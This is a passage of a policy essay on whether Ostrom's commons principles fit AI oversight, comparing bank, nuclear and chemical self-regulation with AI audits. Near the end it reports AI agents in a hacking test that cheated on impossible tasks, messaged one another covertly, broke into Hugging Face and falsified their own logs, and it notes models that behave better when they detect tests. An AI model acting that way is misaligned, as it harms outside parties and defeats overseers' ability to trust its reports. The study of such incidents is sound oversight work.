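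Federal supervisors lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors were also more likely to raise ratings, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) found that banks also reported lower-quality assets when a federal supervisor was in charge. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks reported more overdue loans and held more capital under federal supervisors.

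The banks' later troubles suggest that state supervisors were overlooking real problems, rather than that federal supervisors were too harsh. The more lenient a state supervisor was towards a bank, relative to the federal one, the more likely the bank was to get into serious trouble later. Banks also failed more often in states with lenient supervision.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the theory that state supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs there. In the 2012 draft, however, they had suggested that capture by the industry explained some of the differences between states, so the cause is less certain than the leniency.

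American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax* reports that state supervisors objected to the study, complaining that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve and that the team had not consulted them. The researchers' jobs are a reason to look closely at the data, but the rotation required by law makes it hard to attribute the gap to state supervisors having safer banks.

All of these supervisors were outsiders with legal powers who examined banks periodically, so the study does not compare resident inspectors with visitors. It does show a disadvantage of being close to the community. The farmers of Castellón could be lenient with a neighbour in a dry year because one stolen turn of water did limited harm. A state supervisor who spares a weak bank to protect local borrowers may let its losses grow until the bank fails, and people far outside the state may share the cost.

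### Nuclear operators watching one another

Companies can also inspect each other. American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against every operator, so each had a reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

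INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. All 22 companies licensed to operate or build commercial reactors in the United States are members. Their chief executives dominate its board, and the companies help to write its standards, which often go beyond the law. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review, usually by 18 to 25 experts, and a smaller visit. The teams, which include staff from other operators, watch crews respond to simulated emergencies, give the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and present the results to its chief executive. INPO gives weaker plants more attention between visits.

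A poor INPO evaluation can raise a company's insurance rates. If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions. INPO counts as a community monitor because the operators control it.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to tough private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to federal authority, fines or public embarrassment. The executives had to attend meetings about the plants' evaluations. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units in Michigan but was less clear about two of its coal units in Ohio.

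King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), give the government more credit. Drawing on research by Joseph Rees, they describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which inspected the plant itself each time and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO's current policy is to tell a company about any breach of federal rules and to make sure the NRC finds out if the company does not report it. This gives chief executives a good reason to settle matters in private. The king's court played a similar part in Castellón by dealing with farmers who defied the local guards.

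INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much less common and that the typical plant is available to produce more than 93 per cent of its possible output. But INPO is describing its own success, and these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from peer review. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and operators earn more when their reactors keep running.

INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, on the grounds that staff would be less candid if outsiders could read them. That is plausible, but people living near a reactor can't dismiss a lax reviewer or read the reports, whereas Valencia's water court heard its cases in public.

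### Chemical companies without inspectors

The American chemical industry tried something that looked similar but was much weaker. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but set no target for how much.

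Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the programme did not require anyone else to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rival companies can impose on one another. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

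The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' emissions reductions is weak, because the difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But none of the tests showed that the programme had helped. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it would probably have made anyway.

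King and Lenox think membership may have acted as a "smoke screen". A company could point to the programme when critics complained, and outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. Dirty companies had the most to gain from this. The same danger exists in any industry that gives its own members a badge nobody checks.

Overfishing directly reduces a fisherman's future catch, whereas pollution from one chemical plant mostly harms its neighbours. It harms other chemical companies only if the public finds out and blames the whole industry. The companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people believe as well as what its members do. Nuclear operators share a reputation too, but a serious accident is very hard to hide. There are also far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation limited the competition between them.

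King and Lenox concluded that industry programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the companies but know enough to judge them. The industry later moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct part in improving Responsible Care. Neither account shows whether the new checks reduced pollution.

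### Who can insist on coming in?

The guards on the irrigation canals Ostrom studied seldom needed permission to look, because canals run through open fields. Factories, banks and reactors are closed to outsiders, so an inspector needs access before the other safeguards matter.

| Monitor | Who chooses the monitor? | What gives the monitor access? |
|---|---|---|
| Canal guard in Valencia | The irrigation community | The canal is in plain view |
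| Gujarat auditor, old system | The factory | The law requires an audit, but the factory picks the auditor |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | The researchers, working with the regulator | The factory must use the auditor it is given |
| Resident bank examiner | A public supervisor | Legal power to examine the bank |
| Resident nuclear inspector | The NRC | Legal right to enter the plant |
| INPO review team | INPO, which the operators control | A condition of membership |
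| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company assessed itself | No outside visit required |

Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Bank examiners have similarly broad power to investigate a bank's affairs. A manager who dislikes what an inspector or examiner finds can argue, complain to that person's superiors or try to win them over, but can't lawfully make them leave.

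A legal right of entry takes away a company's simplest defence against an inspector, which is to stop inviting them. INPO's reviewers have no such right and depend on the operators' consent, though an operator that shut them out would still have at least two federal inspectors inside the plant. Legal access does not make an inspector diligent, as the New York Fed's critics argued, and it also has to be enforced. Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they submitted no audit, yet about three in ten submitted none in a typical year, some claiming that the rules did not apply to them.

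## Does AI meet the conditions under which Ostrom's findings hold?

Ostrom's principles describe how people look after something they share and can use up. Before applying them to AI, we have to say what the shared thing is, who uses it and who is harmed by overuse. Several answers are possible, and community monitoring suits some of them much better than others.

### What would the shared resource be?

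For anyone worried about dangerous AI, the obvious candidate for a shared resource is public safety. A developer that cuts its testing short can release a model earlier and keep the profit, while the added risk falls on everyone, much like the damage from an extra animal on Hardin's pasture. *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) treats the risks of emerging technologies as hazards that many people share.

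In Ostrom's sense, the "users" of public safety are the developers, because they deplete it. Chatbot users in the everyday sense belong with the people who bear the risk. Safety is also harder to measure than a fish stock. Nobody knows how much risk from AI the world can bear, or how much one more model adds, so nobody can set a quota.

Public trust is a separate resource. A serious accident at one company could make customers and governments wary of all the others, so the developers themselves would lose. But trust depends on what people know, so a company can protect it by hiding a fault as well as by fixing one. Critics of the chemical industry suspected its Responsible Care program of hiding faults.

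Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes what goes into an AI system as layers that communities could govern together: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy. Of these, data is the least like a pasture, because copying a text leaves it intact for the next person. Garrido-Merchán follows later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess in arguing that the labour and equipment behind the data can still run short. Somebody has to check a collection, document it, host it and keep track of who gave permission.

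People can also spoil shared knowledge by using it carelessly. If developers train their models on the questions in a public test, the scores stop meaning much. Writers and publishers who feel exploited may stop others from reusing their work, which leaves less open data for everyone. Contributors can seldom detect such use because developers disclose little about the sources of their training data.

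Computing power fits better, and Ostrom listed mainframe computers among her examples. A chip running one researcher's job can't run another's at the same time. But its owner can easily lock people out, so a company's data centre is ordinary private property. It becomes a shared resource only when a group or a government pools it, as European countries have done with some of their supercomputers. The operator can then measure exactly how much each researcher uses.

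Groups can share a model too. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together, but each keeps its patients' records and shares only its changes to the model. A hospital that sends corrupted changes harms the others because they rely on the same model.

| Candidate | Who uses it up? | Who loses from overuse? | Can others see the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | AI developers | Mostly the public | Seldom before something goes wrong |
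| Public trust | AI developers | All developers, and people who avoid useful products | They see the accident, but not always the cause |
| Training data and open knowledge | Developers and researchers | Contributors and others who rely on the material | Seldom |
| Pooled computing power | Researchers with an allocation | Other researchers waiting for time | Yes |
| A jointly trained model | The members, such as hospitals | The other members | Partly, because members' contributions are on record |

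The last two rows look most like Ostrom's canals, since the people who could monitor are also the people who bear the losses. These rows are also the least relevant to whether a leading company releases something dangerous. Hospitals might govern a shared model very well, but that would not show whether rival developers would report one another's safety failures. Safety and trust are not among Garrido-Merchán's layers.

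Open access isn't self-government either. Garrido-Merchán contrasts Common Voice, in which volunteers record speech for anyone to use, with LAION-5B, a huge open collection of images and captions. LAION-5B led to disputes about consent and harmful content, and it began without the monitoring or penalties a governed commons would have used to handle them.

### The people who could watch are not the people who get hurt

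On a canal, the harm from cheating stays among the irrigators. Stern lists this among six features that local commons tend to share. The others are a limited area, at most a few thousand users, deliberate use, a common culture, and a resource that recovers fast enough for people to learn from their mistakes. The biggest users of global resources such as the climate are usually not the people who lose most, who may live on another continent or in another century.

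AI has the same mismatch. A farmer who watches the irrigation gate loses water the same day a neighbour cheats. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system falls on people outside the company that built it, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Those people may not know that they are at risk, and they can't observe the company's work the way a farmer can observe a neighbour's.

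Suppose, for example, that a company can save $10 million by skipping a safety test, and that skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million. If the company would bear only 2 per cent of it, skipping the test costs the company $2 million on average, which is less than the $10 million it saves, so it skips the test.

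So far the problem is the same as in Hardin's pasture, and Ostrom showed that herdsmen can solve it by agreeing on a rule and enforcing it. They have reason to do so because together they bear all the damage. But suppose that all the AI developers together would bear only 5 per cent of the damage, or $5 million. Even if they trusted one another completely and never broke an agreement, they would agree to skip the test, because it would cost them more than it saved them.

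Let *K* be the cost of the test, *q* the added chance of an accident without it, *H* the damage and *S* the share of the damage that falls on the developers as a group. Society as a whole gains from the test when

*q* × *H* > *K*,

but the developers gain from requiring it only when

*S* × *q* × *H* > *K*.

On a canal, *S* is close to 1, so the two conditions are nearly the same. If *S* is 5 per cent, the developers would tolerate twenty times as much expected damage as society would before paying for the test. Ostrom's institutions help a group pursue its common interest, but they give it no reason to count losses that fall on everyone else.

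The mismatch also gives developers less reason to monitor each other. Unlike the next farmer in line for water, a developer loses nothing when a rival skips a test and no harm results. If harm does result, the developer might even gain customers, provided that the public doesn't blame the whole industry.

Stern responds by rewriting Ostrom's fourth principle for global resources. He wants monitors to be independent of the main users and accountable to everyone with an interest in the outcome, including those who could be harmed, because the biggest users are best placed to monitor but have an incentive to underreport their use. This keeps Ostrom's demand for accountability but changes whom the monitor answers to. Applied to AI, it would rule out a monitor whom the developers could dismiss, even if that arrangement works well for a canal guard. Stern recognises that independence is difficult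 when monitors depend on users for money or information, and outside evaluators of AI usually need at least information from developers.

A defender of self-regulation could reply that *S* isn't fixed. Executives and engineers are exposed to the same harms as everyone else, courts can make a company pay for damage, and an accident could bring severe regulation. In the example, the developers would want the test once they bore more than a tenth of the damage. This is a good argument for liability laws, but no company can pay out more than it owns, so the largest harms would still fall mostly on others.

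The developers must also believe in the danger. Stern warns that when the science is uncertain, users are tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were right. If the developers in the example thought the added risk was a tenth as large, they would see no gain from the test even if they had to pay for all the damage.

### How do the eight principles fit frontier AI?

Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, list five conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern: the resource is easy to monitor; the resource, its users and their technology change at a moderate pace; the users meet often and know one another; they can easily keep outsiders out; and they support monitoring and enforcement. Few places meet all five, and Dietz and colleagues think good institutions can sometimes make up for the missing conditions. Frontier AI, meaning the most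 capable current models, falls short on most of the five.

The table rates how well frontier AI development meets each of Ostrom's eight principles, with public safety as the shared resource. The ratings are rough judgements, and pooled data or computing power would score better.

| Principle | On a long-lasting canal or pasture | In frontier AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows the canal and who may use it | Few companies build frontier models, but the risks cross every border | Partial |
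| Fit with local conditions | Turns and limits suit the river and the season | Rules must suit models that change within months | Poor |
| Collective choice | Many of those affected help to change the rules | Companies write their own policies, and the public acts mainly through governments | Poor |
| Monitoring | Neighbours and guards see offences and suffer from them | Company staff see most, while those at risk see little | Poor |
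| Graduated sanctions | A first offence does little harm and costs a few pennies | A first offence could be a late form or a disaster | Partial |
| Conflict resolution | A local court decides at once | People who suffer harm mostly depend on slow and costly courts | Poor |
| Right to organise | Rulers leave the users' institutions alone | Companies may make internal rules, but competition law limits joint penalties | Partial |
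| Nested enterprises | Canal, town and king each have a role | Companies, national governments and international bodies have overlapping roles | Partial |

Stern's own comparison, which covers global resources and technological risks in general, looks more hopeful. He rates six of the principles as applicable, one as possibly applicable, and only clear boundaries as inapplicable. But he is judging whether each principle is worth pursuing, and he lists serious obstacles to nearly all of them. A principle can be worth pursuing for AI even though the conditions that made it easy to apply to a canal are missing.

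Boundaries are in one respect easier to draw for AI than for the climate. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on research by Girish Sastry and colleagues, notes that outsiders can detect and measure computing power and deny people access to it. A government could therefore list the frontier developers, whereas nobody could list everyone who burns coal.

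The list would soon go out of date, however, if newcomers learned to build equally capable models with fewer chips. And when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and change the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. A boundary around the developers also leaves out most of the people at risk. It could therefore exclude the people with the best reasons to monitor frontier AI, whereas the boundaries in Ostrom's villages kept out strangers who might take the grass and leave.

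Monitoring is harder still. Dietz and colleagues remark that trees are easier to monitor than fish, and frontier AI is closer to fish in this respect. Competitors can see that a company has released a model and can try it, but they can't see whether the company skipped a test, ignored a warning or used a more dangerous model internally. A farmer in Murcia needed only a clock to check a neighbour's irrigation turn, whereas even a monitor inside an AI company may not recognise an offence, because experts disagree about how much testing is enough. Stern counts uncertainty about what to monitor among the main obstacles to governing global resources.

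Writing rules that people can't easily break in secret would partly remedy this. A promise to train models responsibly is almost impossible to check. A rule that a company must notify the regulator before using more than a certain amount of computing power is easier to check, because large data centres need chips and electricity that leave records. Japanese villages had a similar rule that nobody could enter the commons before opening day. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a company could obey the rule and still release an unsafe model.

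Better ways of recording what happens during training might also make AI easier to monitor. Dietz and colleagues describe a similar change in grazing, where private rights were expensive to enforce until barbed wire made fencing cheap. With AI, someone would still have to be able to insist on seeing the records.

### Can the first penalty be mild?

Graduated sanctions suit offences that do little harm the first time. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a simple model of how they work, using a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate and are scored in years of jail. Each gets one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year, whatever the other does.

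Harré then adds a penalty of λ × *k* years for each defection, where *k* is the number of times the player has already defected and λ is the severity of the rule. Once λ × *k* is greater than 1, the penalty is longer than the time saved by defecting. If λ is 0.4, the penalties for the first four defections are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 years, so a player who considers only the present round defects three times and then stops. Harré says that players who look ahead, including some AI systems, may stop sooner to avoid building up a record.

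His model assumes that somebody sees and counts every defection. If half of them go unnoticed, the same short-sighted player expects only half of each penalty and doesn't stop until six offences are on record, after about twelve defections. Three stolen turns of water are a nuisance, and twelve might be tolerable over several years, but even one release of an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon may be too many.

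Mild penalties are still useful in AI oversight. Graduated sanctions don't require leniency towards a grave first offence. A regulator could send a warning about a late report, fine a company that is repeatedly late, and stop the release of a dangerous model at once. The mild steps would also encourage companies to admit small mistakes. Rule-breakers in Castellón could learn from a small fine, but the worst AI harms have to be prevented. Dietz and colleagues favour institutions that guard against unlikely disasters, even if those institutions perform less well in the short run.

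The problem for shared AI projects is instead that they often lack small penalties. Garrido-Merchán finds graduated sanctions among the least developed parts of AI commons. A group of hospitals may have no response to corrupted contributions except expelling the member responsible, which is a severe penalty for what might have been an honest error.

### Few developers, fierce rivalry and fast change

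The small number of frontier developers ought to help them cooperate. Their leaders can talk to one another, and each company bears a larger share of any harm that stays within the group than it would in a larger group. The companies also expect to deal with one another again, as Ostrom's irrigators did, so one that breaks an agreement today might suffer for it later.

This depends on how much the future matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 now by breaking an agreement but loses 2 in every later round because the others stop cooperating. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, the company can expect nine more and would lose 18 by cheating, so it keeps the agreement. If the chance is 50 per cent, it can expect only one more and would lose 2, so it cheats.

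A developer that believes the leader will soon be too far ahead to catch has much less reason to protect its reputation than an irrigator did, even if that belief is wrong. Farmers also competed for water, but taking an extra hour of it did not give a farmer ownership of the canal.

Fast change makes it harder for AI to meet these conditions. Dietz and colleagues report that arrangements that had sustained resources for centuries often failed when conditions changed quickly. The Spanish irrigators could try a rule through several droughts and adjust it. With AI, a company may replace a model before anyone knows whether the rules for it worked, and the next model may behave differently. Stern thinks that learning from direct experience is not feasible for many global commons, partly because some damage is permanent and we have only one planet on which to experiment. The same might be true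 of the worst AI failures, although people can learn from minor ones.

Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues (2009) argue in *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* that markets and governments are good at producing breakthroughs that promise large profits or military advantage, but are often much worse at anticipating the harm. They also say that society must often make decisions about a new technology before its effects are visible. Farmers who design their own irrigation rules seldom have this problem, because they have watched the river all their lives.

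### What does carry over?

The best argument for applying Ostrom's ideas to AI oversight is that people close to an activity notice things that experts elsewhere miss. Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues recount that after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, that they could protect their flocks from radioactive grass by keeping them out of the valleys. The farmers knew this was impractical because the pastures had no fences.

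In Canada, ignoring such people contributed to a much larger failure, the collapse of the northern cod fishery. During the 1980s, government scientists thought the stock was recovering, and the government set generous catch limits. Fishers near the shore were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates. Dietz and colleagues list the failure to listen to them among the reasons for the collapse. The scientists had also relied on catches from offshore boats and treated several distinct populations as one.

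Engineers who work with an AI model every day, and nurses or teachers who see it fail in ordinary use, may be in a similar position to those fishers. An auditor who ignored them would probably miss a lot. The Cumbrian and Canadian cases support listening to people with local knowledge, but they don't show that such people should appoint the monitor or that they would speak up against their own employer.

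Rules also work better when the people subject to them find them credible. In Maine, lobster fishers' own formal and informal institutions strongly influenced the state's rules, and compliance was very high. Regulators based the rules for cod and similar fish on models that the fishers didn't believe, and compliance was fairly low. Dietz and colleagues think the lobster rules probably helped save the fishery, although they don't credit the rules with the sharp rise in catches after 1986. AI engineers who think a required test is pointless may likewise do the least it allows. Their help in designing the test would be valuable even if someone else decided whether the model had passed.

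One company's accident can also damage the others, which gave nuclear operators a reason to inspect one another. Stern suggests that a good reputation can work like a shared resource and that publicity can influence even multinational companies that nobody has direct authority over. The history of nuclear power supports this less well than it seems to. American companies ordered no new reactors between 1978 and when Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues were writing, and had cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. The slump therefore began before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Public fear can damage a whole industry, but it can arise without an accident and doesn't always depend on how carefully the companies behave.

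The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is also a precedent for protecting something the whole world shares. The concentration of these chemicals in the air had been growing faster than that of carbon dioxide, but the increase slowed by the early 1990s and then appeared to stop. This suggests that success is possible at a large scale. It provides little evidence about monitoring by users, since governments made the treaty and imposed its limits on industry.

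### How much of the literature is evidence?

Most of the literature that applies Ostrom to AI relies on analogy. None of the works here compares frontier developers that have community monitors with developers that don't, and such a comparison would be hard with so few companies.

Dietz and colleagues have the firmest evidence, but it concerns fish, forests and water. They say that researchers have tested the principles less thoroughly for regional and global resources than for local ones. Stern extends the principles to technology by reasoning about how the situations differ, because global commons offer few successes to derive a new list from. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* defends this kind of extension by arguing that local and international problems have a similar underlying logic. That may be true of the temptation to overuse a resource, but it is less true of who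 is harmed by overuse, which is the more important difference in AI.

In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) draw lessons from polycentric governance for AI, with particular attention to self-driving cars. They observe that regulators around the world were considering new rules with little idea of how their efforts could reinforce one another. This observation describes the problem usefully but doesn't test Ostrom's principles. Cars are also a favourable example because crashes happen on public roads, often in front of witnesses, and investigators can examine the wreck.

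Harré's jail game shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real companies behave that way. One of the cases he uses to illustrate his wider theory is a scheduling program at Amazon that gave warehouse workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which led to absences, accidents and protests until, he reports, the company dropped it. Harré blames the fact that workers had no way to influence the schedule or quickly dispute it. That is plausible, but a single case can't exclude other causes. The workers also knew at once that the schedule was hurting them, and the company needed them to turn up. People at risk from a frontier model often can't tell so quickly that it is harming them, and its developer often doesn't depend on them.

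Stock exchange circuit breakers, another of Harré's examples, fit Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions less well than he suggests. A circuit breaker automatically halts trading for everyone when prices move too sharply, whether or not anyone broke a rule, and it doesn't become more severe for repeat offenders. It is a safety device, and a better model for stopping a dangerous AI system than a small fine would be.

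Garrido-Merchán comes closer to evidence about AI because he examines real institutions, including public supercomputers, data cooperatives and BLOOM, a language model that an open group of researchers built together. He rates on a four-point scale how far such institutions have developed each of Ostrom's principles, and calls the result "a map, not a measurement". He finds, for example, that public computing programmes are good at monitoring use but often let administrators, rather than users, decide who gets computing time. The ratings can't show that following the principles made any of these projects last longer or work better, because he did not measure their results against a comparison group.

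In 2007 Ostrom warned against treating any single institution as a cure for every resource problem. She noted that Arun Agrawal had found about 30 variables that might affect whether self-government succeeds, and that a solution that works now may fail when conditions change. Dietz and colleagues had already reported that government, private and community ownership of forests had each succeeded in some cases and failed in others. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues had suggested that a diversity of institutions might matter as much as a diversity of species.

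Ostrom's warning applies to community monitoring as much as to central control, and it doesn't settle whether one regulator or several should oversee AI. Setting up monitors like the irrigators' guards inside an AI company, without asking who would suffer if they ignored violations, would go against her warning.

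## What can auditors learn about AI systems from outside the company?

Developers can't dismiss a truly independent auditor, which avoids one weakness of having them monitor one another. But while a canal inspector can see the water, an AI auditor may only be able to send prompts and read the system's replies. How much the auditor can learn depends mainly on how much the company shows.

### Queries, internals and documents

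*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of this problem. Most of its terms come from software testing, but it added "outside-the-box" access, which covers the material around a model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's queries | Examples of good and bad behaviour |
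| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More efficient searches for failures |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, and the ability to retrain it | Hidden abilities, and some causes of failures |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Shortcuts in development, and gaps in the company's tests |

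Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but can't easily rule one out. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answers. If the model gave dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000 such prompts, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If people send the model 100 million similar prompts a day, it could still give nearly 100,000 dangerous answers daily. Even this estimate assumes that the auditor's prompts resemble real ones, and people who want a dangerous answer will look for unusual prompts.

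An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether it still has harmful knowledge that it normally refuses to share. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but a white-box auditor can check whether its internal state distinguishes the two groups. If it doesn't, such flattery is unlikely, though methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

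*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system, works on any model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also says that black-box results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That has become harder to defend, because Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave more safely. An audit that finds no problems might therefore show only that the model recognised the test.

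Auditors can sometimes get deeper access without working in the company's offices. Casper and colleagues describe online systems that would let auditors run white-box tests on the developer's computers without copying the model. They also suggest secure rooms on site, and contracts like those that bar financial auditors from leaking secrets.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial AI products. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers that use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the software within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

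The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a passing ratio or require auditors to check whether the software measures anything useful. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. An app that made this mistake equally often for men and women could still have a ratio of 1 for both.

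Few employers published an audit. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) reported that, of 391 employers checked, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices telling applicants about the software. The law applies only when the software plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A company with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring the law.

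In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department rarely looked for violations itself, though it has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work well, since rejected applicants can seldom tell whether software was to blame.

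New York's experience provides little evidence about what a skilled auditor could find, because most employers never published an audit. Rules for frontier AI avoid part of this problem by covering a small number of large developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to using qualified independent evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements.

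Developers covered by the Illinois law hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The law requires each developer to publish a framework describing its approach to catastrophic risks, but a company could pass a compliance audit by fully following a weak framework. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish what they find.

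### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, has checked safety claims by reviewing documents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the full report and a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and interviewed key staff. It also asked Anthropic to confirm in writing the assumptions its judgement depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

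Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the published report, which METR thought were justified. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had corrected some of them. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion.

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence came from a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI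 could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what had been wrong.

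A reviewer who isn't stationed inside a company can therefore contradict it in public. But this kind of review has limits. METR published its review after Anthropic had released the model. METR was assessing an argument Anthropic had written, and relied partly on documents Anthropic had chosen to share. It wasn't a complete outsider either, because one of its staff had spent three weeks that March testing Anthropic's internal monitoring.

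### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how this happened. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded.

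On 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they all installed software from the same internal store, and they began leaving one another messages there by creating folders. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

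Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without completing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login details exposed online. The next day others uploaded malicious datasets and began running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face had cut off their access by 13 July.

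The agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the false entries it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. An auditor who reads a company's logs may therefore have to check whether the AI has altered them.

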